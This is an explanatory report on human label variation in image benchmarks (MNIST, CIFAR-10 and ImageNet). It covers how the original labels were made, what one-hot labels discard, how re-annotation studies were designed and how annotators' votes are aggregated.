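# Human label variation in image benchmarks: what single labels discard and what re-annotation reveals

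## What a single label keeps and what it discards

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the numerals 0 to 9 for handwritten digits, or "cat", "ship" and "truck" for photographs. Researchers compare the programs that do this, called classifiers or models, on benchmarks, which are public collections of images with answers. Three of the most used are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). Each gives an image a single class, called its label. People sometimes disagree about the same image, so several research groups have re-annotated parts of these benchmarks by asking new people to judge images that already had labels. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) re-annotated 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in *Human uncertainty makes classification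 more robust* and named the result CIFAR-10H. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) re-annotated several thousand handwritten and synthetic digits in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, which this report calls the digit study.

Developers usually fit a model to a benchmark's training set and then measure it on the test set, which holds images not used in training. For each test image, a modern classifier outputs a probability for every class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose most probable class matches the label. A model that gives "cat" 51% and one that gives it 99% are both scored as correct if the label is "cat" and as wrong if it is "dog".

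MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculated that four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse than another with 95% confidence, because both are tested on the same images. When the best models make few mistakes, a handful of doubtful labels can determine their ranking.

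For training, the label has to take the same form as the model's output, a list of probabilities. It is usually a one-hot label, which gives one class probability 1 and every other class 0. The one-hot label for the digit 4 is a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the fifth place (the first place is for the digit 0) and 0 everywhere else.

### Where the original labels came from

None of the three benchmarks got its labels from a panel of people voting among the classes.

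MNIST's digits come from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and five hundred high school students. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that each form had entries for 130 digits, thirteen of each. Pavlovic and colleagues trace the labels to the writing process, so an image is a 7 because somebody set out to write a 7. They are right about the origin, but other people also checked the labels before they were final. NIST advertises the classifications in its full collection as "hand checked".

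*Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes the laborious checking in detail. A program cut the employees' forms into single characters and matched these, in order, to a reference string for each form. It cut 11.2% of the characters wrongly, so the characters and the string often fell out of alignment, and one laboratory worker spent about six months comparing characters with their assigned classes. For the students' forms, NIST used a recognition program to propose the classes, but it was right only about 90% of the time. People then viewed screens of up to 1,024 characters with the same proposed class and marked those that did not belong. In a later pass, they could accept, reject or reclassify the doubtful characters one at a time. They could not assume that the writers had copied correctly,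 because writers sometimes swapped characters or wrote a wrong one on purpose.

Wilkinson and colleagues saw a weakness in this procedure. A checker looking at a screen full of fours may accept a character that the same person would call a nine if it stood alone. They also devised four ambiguous shapes that together can stand for all ten digits: one for 1 and 7, one for 3 and 5, one for 4 and 9, and one for 0, 2, 6 and 8. They thought most real digits were unambiguous, but they did not test this with several readers. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) goes further, stating that humans recognize essentially all MNIST digits.

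MNIST mixes digits written by students and Census employees, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou traced the images back to their writers and found that students wrote the first 5,001 test digits and only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are very clean and add little to the test error, so most of the difficult cases are in the students' half of the test set.

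CIFAR-10's creators started from photographs that already had a noisy label, the search term that had found each one. They paid students to label the images, and asked each student to go through those found under one class name or a narrower term ("cargo ship" for "ship") and reject everything that did not belong. An image belonged if the student would be likely to name that class when asked what the main object was. The instructions treated wrongly including an image as worse than wrongly excluding one, and the creators then checked every label themselves. A procedure like this removes many doubtful images, but some remained. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because it still contains examples close to the boundary between two classes.

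In ImageNet, the search query had even more influence on the label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) reconstructs the procedure. ImageNet's creators picked classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and sent the words for each class to several search engines, sometimes with the parent term added ("whippet dog" for "whippet"). Every picture a search returned received the searched class as its proposed label. Crowd workers then saw a grid of pictures with a description of that one class and selected every picture that contained such an object. They were told to ignore clutter. A picture entered ImageNet if a convincing majority selected it. The workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. If a search for one terrier breed returned a photograph of another, a worker with no special knowledge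 of dogs would probably have selected it.

So in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, people mostly confirmed or rejected a class that came from another source. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice as collapsing several annotators' answers into a majority vote, which discards information that somebody once had. The situation is worse for these three benchmarks, because nobody had tallied votes across the classes before re-annotation.

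### Two images with the same label

Suppose that fifty people each assign an image to one class. The shares of people who choose each class are an estimate of the image's label distribution, since another fifty people would give slightly different shares. The class with the largest share is the mode. The one-hot label for the mode is called the majority label, although the mode need not have more than half the votes and, with ten classes, could have as few as six of the fifty.

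A common measure of how spread out a label distribution is, and one that Singh and colleagues use, is its entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of class $c$, then

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

where a class without votes contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 bit when the votes divide evenly between two classes, and about 3.32 bits when they spread evenly over ten.

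Take two photographs. All fifty people call one of them a cat. On the other, 26 say cat and 24 say dog.

| | Clear photograph | Split photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for cat and dog | 50 and 0 | 26 and 24 |
| Label distribution | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| Majority label | cat | cat |
| One-hot label | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Entropy | 0 bits | 0.999 bits |

For the split photograph the sum is $-(0.52 \log_2 0.52 + 0.48 \log_2 0.48) = 0.491 + 0.508 = 0.999$, just below the maximum of 1 for two classes. The one-hot labels are still identical, and no one can recover the votes from the label alone. Even with cat and dog as the only options, 25 different tallies, from 26–24 to 50–0, produce the label "cat". With ten classes, fifty votes can produce about 12.6 billion different tallies, which are all reduced to one of ten labels.

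A single label records the most common answer, but not how common it was or which answer came second. Entropy does not recover the second answer, because a split between cat and dog has the same entropy as a split between cat and truck in the same proportions. Peterson and colleagues care about this difference because a model that mistakes a dog for a cat has arguably learned more than one that mistakes it for a truck. Top-1 accuracy treats the two mistakes alike. It also counts "dog" as a full error on the split photograph, even though 24 of the fifty people would have given the same answer.

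The idea of keeping the whole distribution predates all of these benchmarks. In 1992, Wilkinson and colleagues proposed describing each digit image with ten probabilities that sum to 1, each giving the chance, over a given set of writers and readers, that the image represents a particular digit. They argued that an ideal recognition system would output these probabilities as its confidences. However, they could not supply the probabilities, and MNIST was released with one digit label per image.

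### The expected-loss argument

Whether the discarded information matters depends on what we want from a model. Peterson and colleagues argue that it matters for the ordinary goal of training. Their argument starts from the loss, a number that grows as a model's prediction gets worse.

Training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest total loss over the images and labels at hand:

$$\min_f \sum_{i} L(f, x_i, y_i).$$

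But the real aim is a small loss on images that the model has yet to meet. An image $x$ does not always settle its class. Write $p(y=c \mid x)$ for the probability that class $c$ is the right one given what the image shows. The loss to expect on that image is then an average over all the classes, each weighted by its probability:

$$\sum_c L(f, x, y=c)\, p(y=c \mid x).$$

Replacing the distribution with the modal label sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, which reduces the sum to a single term. That term equals the full sum for any model prediction only if every other class has probability zero. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the modal label is an optimal substitute only under that condition. They treat disagreement among people over an image as evidence that the condition fails.

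For the split photograph, whether a confident model (99% cat, 1% dog) scores better than a hesitant one (52% cat, 48% dog) depends on whether they are scored against the one-hot label or the votes. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Against the one-hot label "cat", the confident model has a loss of 0.01 and the hesitant one 0.65. Against the votes, the confident model's expected loss is $0.52 \times 0.01 + 0.48 \times 4.61$, or about 2.22, and the hesitant model's is 0.69. Training on the one-hot label therefore pushes a model toward the confidence that the loss averaged over the votes penalizes.

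The distribution of human votes may differ from $p(y \mid x)$. Nobody can observe $p(y \mid x)$ for photographs, so Peterson and colleagues propose the human label distribution as the best available estimate, expecting it to reflect the true probabilities better than a one-hot label does. That is plausible but not guaranteed. Suppose people split evenly over whether blurred photographs of a certain kind show cats, when 80% of them do. Their votes would then underestimate the probability of a cat. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution is itself the correct target, not an estimate of anything else. This avoids the problem of estimating $p(y \mid x)$, but it changes the goal from predicting what the photograph shows to predicting what people will say about it.

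The other limit concerns the loss function. If a model is scored only on whether its top answer is right, it does best by naming the most probable class, so it needs only the mode. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes the contrast in a simplified setting. Each item belongs to one of two classes, $m$ annotators label it independently, and the chance of each answer depends on the item's position relative to a boundary that all annotators share. The paper compares a model fitted to all the answers with one fitted to the majority votes. Given enough items, both models find the right boundary, but the majority-vote model is overconfident by a factor that grows roughly with $\sqrt{m}$.

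A model trained on majority labels learns how likely a majority is to choose a class, rather than how likely an individual annotator is. If each annotator says "cat" with probability 0.6, a majority of five says "cat" about 68% of the time and a majority of 51 about 93% of the time. Adding annotators therefore makes the majority label more reliable but a worse guide to how far people agree.

Cheng and colleagues also give a reason to use majority votes. When the assumed link between items and answers is correct, a model fitted to every answer estimates the boundary more efficiently. With $m$ annotators per item, its variance falls in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for majority votes. When that link is wrong, or the annotators differ in ways the model does not account for, extra annotators stop improving the all-answers model but still improve the majority-vote model at the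 slower rate. Majority votes can therefore be safer when there is no good way to model the uncertainty.

### Variation, disagreement and error

This section treats the spread of votes as information, but for most of the history of annotation, people treated it as noise. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022), which is mainly about language data, proposed the term "human label variation" for the part that is not noise, defined as plausible variation in annotation. The definition assumes that annotators usually give their best judgment. Their answers can still differ because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or more than one answer is correct.

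Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, one person can answer "dog" and another "bicycle" without contradicting each other. "Variation" does not include errors, such as slips of attention. Plank accepts a single truth where people largely agree, and gives as one example the question of whether an image contains a bird.

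In image benchmarks the differences between annotators have at least five sources.

- Slips. An annotator clicks the wrong button, or loses concentration late in a long session. The same person would answer differently a minute later.
- Poor image quality. Low resolution, an object partly hidden behind another, or clutter can remove the details that would settle the class.
- A shape between two classes. A handwritten 4 with a nearly closed top is perfectly sharp and still close to a 9. Pavlovic and colleagues give the case of a digit that its writer meant as a 7 and that most observers may see as a 1.
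- Several objects. Tsipras and colleagues studied 10,000 ImageNet images and found objects from two or more of the benchmark's classes in 2,156 of them. In 650 of these, most annotators picked something other than the labeled object as the main one. A typical case is a picture with the label "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, in which the military uniform is more prominent.
- Overlapping class definitions. Some ImageNet classes have names that are practically synonyms, so two annotators can agree about what they see and still choose different classes. CIFAR-10's creators avoided one such overlap by excluding pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck".

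Only slips are clearly errors in Plank's sense, and the last two sources are clearly variation. Poor image quality is harder to classify. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, expect little genuine variation in a task like telling cats from dogs, because the animal photographed was one or the other. They attribute more of the observed differences to error, which for them includes blur and the detail lost when a scene becomes a small file. Under Plank's definition, if two people do their best with a blurred animal and give different answers, both answers are plausible, so the difference counts as variation. Plank's definition seems more useful for studying annotators, since neither person made a mistake that more care would have prevented. Gruber and colleagues also point out that the usual reasoning is circular, because researchers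 infer from varied answers that a task is subjective and then cite its subjectivity to explain why the answers vary.

A statistical way to separate the sources comes from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, who borrow it from survey research. They write the error of annotator $i$ on item $j$ at occasion $t$ as a sum,

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

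where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ a lasting tendency of the annotator and $\sigma_{ijt}$ whatever was particular to the moment, such as fatigue. The middle term covers something that the list above leaves out, namely that people differ in knowledge. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a dog breeder and a layperson will differ over them every time. The formula presupposes one true label per item, and Chew and colleagues extend it to tasks in which the true label may differ from one annotator to the next.

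To estimate these terms, a researcher needs to know who gave which answer and, preferably, to have some people label the same image twice. A label distribution includes neither kind of information, so a tally of 48 to 2 looks the same whether two people made a mistake or noticed a second animal at the edge of the frame. Plank therefore urges dataset creators to publish each annotator's answers along with any summary.

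## Choosing the images, the annotators and the question

The choice of images, question and annotators limits what researchers can learn from re-annotating a benchmark. If they collect judgments only on images that a program flagged as suspicious, they cannot estimate how common disagreement is across the whole benchmark. Similarly, annotators who may pick only one class cannot report that they saw two.

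### Which images

The simplest option is to use every image in the test set. Peterson and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10H, collecting answers for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so any rate computed from those answers describes the whole test set. CIFAR-10 was small enough to make this affordable. They also expected its low resolution to make people's answers vary more, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly distinct classes that a modest number of answers would show little variation.

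When every image is re-annotated, much of the effort goes into images that nobody finds difficult. In their 2021 paper *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller instead used an algorithm to choose the images. They searched ten benchmarks, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet they used the 50,000-image validation set, because the labels of the official test set are not public.

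Their method, called confident learning, starts with a model that predicts the class of each test image without having trained on that image. The algorithm compares these predictions with the labels to estimate how often images of one class carry the label of another, for instance how often a tiger has the label "cheetah". The estimates add up to an expected number of wrong labels. The algorithm then ranks the images by a margin,

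$$\hat p(\text{label} \mid x) - \max_{c \neq \text{label}} \hat p(c \mid x),$$

which is the probability that the model gives to the label minus the highest probability that it gives to any other class. It flags the images with the lowest margins, as many as the expected number of wrong labels. This produced 100 images in MNIST, 275 in CIFAR-10 and 5,440 in ImageNet, so people had to check only about one ImageNet image in nine.

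This is an efficient way to find bad labels but a poor way to count them, as Northcutt and colleagues showed with a second check. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, experts reviewed one random image that the algorithm had not flagged and, where one existed, one that it had. They found a problem with the label in 41.4% of the flagged images and in 16.0% of the others. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, an estimate for the whole set has to give them most of the weight:

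$$0.11 \times 41.4\% + 0.89 \times 16.0\% \approx 18.8\%.$$

Northcutt and colleagues put the figure at close to 20%, up from the 6% they had confirmed among flagged images alone, so most of the problems were in images the algorithm had not flagged. Their "errors" include images that show both the labeled class and another one. These images account for 9.1 of the 16.0 points, so 20% is not the share of ImageNet labels that are wrong under the benchmark's own definitions.

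An algorithm of this kind also misses a wrong label when the model has learned to make the same mistake. The same risk applies to ReaL ("reassessed labels"), the new labels for the ImageNet validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). Beyer and colleagues kept the original label if all the models they consulted agreed with it, and sent only the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 images to human annotators. But the models had learned from ImageNet's training labels, which came from the same procedure as the validation labels, so they may have agreed because of a shared bias rather than because the image was clear.

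Pavlovic and colleagues sampled digits by difficulty because they wanted many difficult ones, but not only suspicious ones. They drew on MNIST and on Ambiguous-MNIST, synthetic digits that other researchers made by blending two digits in a generative model and labeling the results with a classifier. They rejected a Swedish collection of historical digits because a small network learned all of it easily, and another synthetic collection because most of its images looked like half of one digit laid over half of another. They also removed 1,392 exact duplicates from the 12,000 images of Ambiguous-MNIST, since a model trained on a copy of a test image has an unfair advantage.

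To measure difficulty they used dataset cartography, which follows a model's predictions during training. They trained a network with a single hidden layer and recorded, after each pass over the data (an epoch), the probability that it gave to each image's existing label. If these probabilities are $q_1, \dots, q_T$ over $T$ epochs, the image's confidence $\bar q$ and variability $s$ are their mean and standard deviation:

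$$\bar q = \frac{q_1 + \dots + q_T}{T}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(q_1-\bar q)^2 + \dots + (q_T-\bar q)^2}{T}}.$$

They then defined three groups of MNIST images.

| Group | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 0.7 | below 0.125 |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.125 |
| Hard | below 0.3 | below 0.125 |

If the network gives an image's label probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 in five epochs, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the image counts as ambiguous. If the probabilities stay near 0.1, it counts as hard. A wrong label would produce the same pattern, so the hard group probably contains unusually many mislabelled images. Pavlovic and colleagues stopped after five epochs on MNIST because the network would otherwise have learned nearly all the images, making the differences between them harder to see. For Ambiguous-MNIST they used 20 epochs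 and a variability threshold of 0.1.

The final sample has 3,045 MNIST digits and 2,484 synthetic ones. Most of the images are still easy, because Pavlovic and colleagues required at least 150 easy images per digit for training. In a preliminary test on ordinary MNIST images, 150 per digit had been enough for LeNet, a small image classifier, to reach about 95% accuracy. The sample is nevertheless much harder than MNIST, and LeNet reached only about 85% accuracy on its test portion, measured against the original labels.

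Rates from such a sample describe the sample. When Pavlovic and colleagues report that about 3% of the MNIST labels changed, this does not mean that 3% of all MNIST labels would change. To estimate a rate for the whole benchmark, a researcher needs the rate $r_h$ in each group $h$ and the group's share $W_h$ of the full benchmark, and then computes

$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h\, r_h .$$

The correction can be large. In a hypothetical benchmark, 95% of the images are easy, 3% ambiguous and 2% hard. A researcher re-annotates 200 from each group, and the label changes for 1 easy image, 20 ambiguous ones and 60 hard ones. The raw rate is 81 out of 600, or 13.5%. The weighted rate is $0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.03 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 30\%$, or about 1.4%. The weighted rate also depends heavily on rare label changes in the easy group, where three changes instead of one would raise the estimate to 2.3%.

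Weighting would solve only part of the problem in the digit study, because the three groups leave gaps. For example, an image with a confidence of 0.8 and a variability of 0.2 belongs to none of them and could not be selected, so the sample contains no information about images like it. A plain random sample avoids both the weights and the gaps, but a few thousand random MNIST digits would include few difficult ones.

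### What to ask

With ten classes, annotators can see all the options at once. Peterson and colleagues placed the ten class names around each image, shuffled their positions between participants, and asked people to click one as quickly and accurately as possible. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, later calculated from the published answers that the median click took about 1.8 seconds on the images they studied.

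A single click doesn't record how unsure the annotator was. Collins and colleagues describe an image that every annotator is 51% sure belongs to one class and 49% sure belongs to another. They all click the first class, so the label distribution shows perfect agreement about an image that everyone could barely decide on. An even split between cat and dog is also ambiguous, because it could come from 50 people who were all guessing or from two confident groups of 25.

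Collins and colleagues created CIFAR-10S to record annotators' doubt directly, asking 248 people to judge 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They chose 886 of the images because their CIFAR-10H votes were the most spread out, so rates measured on CIFAR-10S don't apply to CIFAR-10 as a whole either. Each annotator named the most probable class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100, could do the same for a second class, and ticked every class that the image definitely did not show. Collins and colleagues stopped at two classes because, by their count, two classes received all the votes for about 77% of CIFAR-10H images. They also asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, a technique known to produce more representative answers. This shifts the question somewhat, from what the annotator sees to what other people would say.

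These richer answers took a median of 32 seconds each, so six annotators need about 192 seconds per image, compared with about 92 seconds for 51 single clicks. The method therefore needs fewer people but about twice the working time. This suits fields where qualified annotators are scarce, such as medicine, but not crowdsourcing platforms with thousands of available workers.

Pavlovic and colleagues asked for no numbers. For each of the ten digits, an annotator answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". One person could accept an image as both a 4 and a 9, accept the 4 and be unsure about the 9, or reject all ten digits, which CIFAR-10H's format did not allow for its classes. They chose this format on the basis of research on surveys and human judgment:

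- People are poor at expressing their confidence as a number. They show little general overconfidence on questions with two options, but a great deal when they have to state a numerical range that should contain the right answer.
- When a form tells people to select all the options that apply, many pick the first plausible one and give the rest little thought. Survey researchers call this satisficing. Answering "yes" or "no" to each option makes people consider it separately.
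- Yes-or-no questions produce more consistent answers between annotators than rating scales, and detect subtle flaws more reliably.
- An "unsure" option does not encourage satisficing, and it marks images that models also tend to find difficult.

They included an "unsure" answer for each digit because one overall confidence score would not show which digits the annotator doubted. They left examples of correctly expressed uncertainty out of the instructions because annotators tend to imitate examples. A session of about 70 images typically took 14.6 minutes, or roughly 12.5 seconds for the ten answers on each image.

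The argument for asking about each class separately seems stronger than the argument against probabilities. Stating a range for an unknown quantity differs from saying that a picture is 70% likely to show a truck, so overconfidence in the first task is weak evidence about the second. Collins and colleagues accept that people's probability judgments are biased, but argue that a careful procedure can still elicit them reliably and that forcing an unsure person to choose one class loses even more information. But their own data suggest that the probabilities add little. They trained models on labels that kept each annotator's two chosen classes but weighted them equally. The average loss on held-out CIFAR-10H distributions was 1.300, compared with 1.281 when the labels used all the information, each with a margin of about 0.06. Collins and colleagues count this as a benefit of asking for probabilities,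 but the difference is well within that margin.

Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how much doubt they need before choosing "unsure", and that the combined labels ignore those differences. Beyer and colleagues tried to fix the threshold by asking annotators to answer "yes" if they were 95% sure that a class was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. This gives everyone the same rule, but it requires annotators to estimate their confidence as a number, which Pavlovic and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also makes "maybe" cover everything from a slight doubt to a complete guess.

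Nobody can answer a thousand such questions about every ImageNet photograph, so researchers have to shorten the list. Northcutt and colleagues cut it to two classes, the image's existing label and the class that their algorithm proposed. A crowd worker saw a flagged image, both classes and example images of each, then chose the label, the proposal, both or neither. An answer took about five seconds.

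The format makes it hard to discover a third class. Experts who reviewed some of the same ImageNet images, spending about 67 seconds on each, decided that neither class was right in 10.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the crowd workers. The crowd workers also endorsed the proposed class more often (24.7% against 17.7%). Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better class that was not among the options. Their design also tests whether a label is correct and does not measure how much annotators vary. A label counted as correct when three of five workers saw the labeled class, even if the image was as contested as the cat and dog photograph in the previous section.

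Beyer and colleagues showed annotators as many as eight candidate classes at once. This corrects a weakness of ImageNet's original procedure, in which workers judged one class at a time. A worker who sees only "passenger car" may accept it for a vehicle that "school bus" describes better.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, asked annotators for much more. For ReImageNet, their re-annotation of all 50,000 validation images, annotators drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belonged to an ImageNet class, and assigned one or more classes to each box. The boxes show which object a label refers to, which a list of classes for the whole image does not. Annotators also marked toys and drawings, reflections, and objects they could identify only by reading text in the picture. If they could not decide on a class, they pressed a "Not sure"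 button and the object went to a later round of checking.

Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but those who zoomed in kept finding things only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person had looked. They then changed the instruction to label only what is "immediately noticeable". The instruction can change the results considerably. Volkov and colleagues found more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the images, compared with 14.9% in ReaL, and they attribute their high figure to the first instruction.

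Volkov and colleagues also rewrote some class definitions to fit the pictures. The dictionary definition of ImageNet's "ear, spike" class is a spike of grain, but nearly all its images show corn. Before labeling a class, annotators looked through its images and wrote a working definition in a shared table. This makes the labels more consistent, but they note that a mistake in the table affects every image of that class.

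### How many people, and who

The number of answers per image varies about tenfold between these collections.

| Collection | Images that people judged | Question | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | one of ten classes | 47 to 63 per image, about 51 on average |
| CIFAR-10S | 1,000 | one or two classes with probabilities, and classes ruled out | about 6 per image |
| Digit study | about 5,530 | yes, no or unsure for each digit | 3 to 10 per image, about 6 on average |
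| Northcutt and colleagues, ImageNet | 5,440 | label, proposal, both or neither | 5 per image |
| ReaL | 24,889 | yes, no or maybe for up to eight classes | 5 per image |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | a box around every noticeable object | a team of 7 |

Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and removed 14 of them for inattention. The other 2,557 judged 200 images each, producing the 511,400 judgments in CIFAR-10H. A session took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50.

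The digit study's main text and appendix give different numbers of annotators. The main text gives 480, who each labelled about 70 images, while the appendix gives 160 from France, Germany and the United States. The appendix also lists how many images received each number of annotations, from 3 to 10, which comes to 33,594 annotations. At 70 images each, 480 people would produce 33,600 annotations and 160 people only 11,200, so 160 makes sense only as the number of annotators per country.

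Whether six annotators are enough depends on the purpose. If a share $p$ of all people would choose a class, the share among $m$ independent annotators has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} .$$

When people are evenly divided, the standard error of the observed proportion is about 0.20 for six annotators and 0.07 for 51. Six single choices are therefore a poor measure of how divided people are over a particular image. With a true split of 60 to 40, the less common answer wins among six annotators 18% of the time, and the two answers tie 28% of the time. Per-class answers carry more information than single choices, but the result still depends on which six people happened to see the image.

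The individual errors matter less when training a model because they partly cancel out over thousands of images. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude from their experiments that six careful annotations per image are enough to improve calibration and that fifty are not required. Six answers may still describe an individual image poorly.

The number of annotators also affects which images count as unanimous. If one person in ten would give a different answer, three annotators will all agree 73% of the time, six 53%, ten 35%, and 51 less than 1%. Some of the images that Pavlovic and colleagues class as unanimous would become contested with more annotators, and the shares of unanimous images in their study and in CIFAR-10H are not comparable.

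The choice of annotators matters most where knowledge or habit affects the answer. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited annotators in three countries because people there write some digits, such as 1 and 7, differently. They aimed for at least two annotators from each country per image and found no notable regional differences. Collins and colleagues recruited only people in the United States whose first language was English, which is probably a minor limitation for pictures of frogs and trucks.

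The problem is more serious for ImageNet, which has many breeds and species. Volkov and colleagues argue that a majority vote reduces random mistakes but does not correct a mistake that most annotators share. They cite earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels on closely related species. They trained seven annotators in-house, aged 16 to 50, divided the classes into 97 related groups, and assigned each group, where possible, to someone familiar with the subject. The team included dog and car enthusiasts but no wildlife experts, so its members looked up species on iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. All seven had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues warn that the annotators may have missed nuances in classes such as "abaya", a robe worn mainly in parts of the Middle East and North Africa.

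A small team that discusses its difficult cases can apply one standard consistently. But such a team is unsuited to measuring human label variation, because discussion removes differences between its annotators. ReImageNet lists the correct classes for each image, but not the share of people who would choose each one.

Every collection needs protection against careless work. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious image every 20 trials and excluded anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. Pavlovic and colleagues accepted only people with a past approval rate of at least 99%, gave each three clean digits to label, and excluded anyone who missed one. Such checks identify people who are not paying attention, but some slips remain in the data because a careful person can still click the wrong button once.

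The check images have to be ones on which no reasonable person would disagree. If researchers excluded everyone who often departed from the original labels, they would remove much of the variation they set out to measure, and the new labels would agree with the old ones partly because of the exclusions. Collins and colleagues avoided this by never excluding anyone for low accuracy alone. They looked for contradictions, such as naming a class as most probable and also ruling it out, and used agreement with the CIFAR-10 labels only to decide whether to exclude people who had contradicted themselves.

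Volkov and colleagues monitored their annotators by giving several of them the same images without telling them, then comparing the results. The annotators sometimes found out when they discussed a problem. The comparisons also exposed gaps in the guidelines, which led to repeated revisions during the work.

### The pull of model suggestions

Annotators can't keep ImageNet's thousand class names in mind, so models have to suggest some of the answers. Beyer and colleagues began with 19 models, which together suggested an average of 13 classes per image. After five computer vision experts labeled 256 images from these suggestions, Beyer and colleagues looked for a smaller set of models that would still propose nearly every class the experts had accepted. Six models proposed 97.1% of those classes and reduced the average to 7.4 suggestions per image. The experts chose only from the original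 suggestions, so the 97.1% does not account for correct classes that all 19 models missed.

Volkov and colleagues let annotators add any class. To help them, they displayed up to five boxes from an object detector and the 20 most likely classes according to OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had used a similar display to re-annotate 625 classes. They report that it prevented many omissions but may have introduced bias. Volkov and colleagues also warn that suggestions "may still nudge annotators towards certain labels", even when annotators are free to ignore them.

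A second round of labeling in the earlier project gives some idea of how often annotators follow a suggestion. Kisel and colleagues selected 2,972 images whose new labels did not include the original one. For each image, annotators saw four answers in random order and without their sources: the original label, the new label, and the predictions of SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o, two models that work with both images and text. When GPT-4o disagreed with the new label, annotators switched to its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

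Kisel and colleagues take this as evidence that such models can help people find mistakes, and that is probably part of the explanation. Hiding the source stops annotators from deferring to a model's reputation, but they can still accept a plausible answer they would never have thought of. The experiment cannot separate this effect from help in finding mistakes, because annotators saw GPT-4o's answer for every image. A researcher could separate the two by showing the suggestions for a random half of the images and comparing the labels.

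The difference matters when the same model is later scored on the labels. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 images rose from about 34% before the second round to 55% after it, but the annotators had seen its answers when they changed the labels. For ReImageNet's final round of checking, which was unfinished at publication, Volkov and colleagues replaced the earlier suggestions with those of multimodal models like GPT-4o. Any gain these models show on the new labels could therefore come partly from having helped to produce them.

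## Turning several annotations into one label or a distribution

Suppose six people judge one handwritten digit in the digit study's format, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each numeral from 0 to 9. Three accept only 7. A fourth accepts 7 and is unsure about 1, a fifth is unsure about both, and the sixth accepts only 1. To train or score a classifier with these answers, a researcher has to reduce them to one class or a list of probabilities. There are several ways to do this, and they do not always produce the same majority label.

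### Counting and averaging votes

The simplest case is one in which each annotator chooses a single class. If $n_c$ of $m$ annotators choose class $c$, the majority label is the class with the highest count:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c n_c .$$

This can be less than half of the votes. Northcutt and colleagues instead required three votes out of five, so a 2–2–1 split left a label unconfirmed.

When two classes tie for the most votes, a tie-breaking rule has to choose the label. Much software returns the first class in the list, which would turn every tie between the digits 1 and 7 into a 1. A random choice treats the classes equally. Keeping the benchmark's original label is also defensible, but it makes changes in the most common label look rarer. With only two classes, ties require an even number of annotators. If those ties are broken at random, adding a sixth annotator to five doesn't improve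 the label, because six votes pick the more common answer exactly as often as five.

To keep the whole distribution, a researcher divides each count by the number of annotators:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{n_c}{m}.$$

The average of the annotators' labels is right for every class over many panels, but a single small panel can give a class a probability of 0 even though some people would choose it. If 5% of people would read a digit as a 2, there is a 74% chance that none of six annotators will, and the label distribution will then give 2 a probability of 0.

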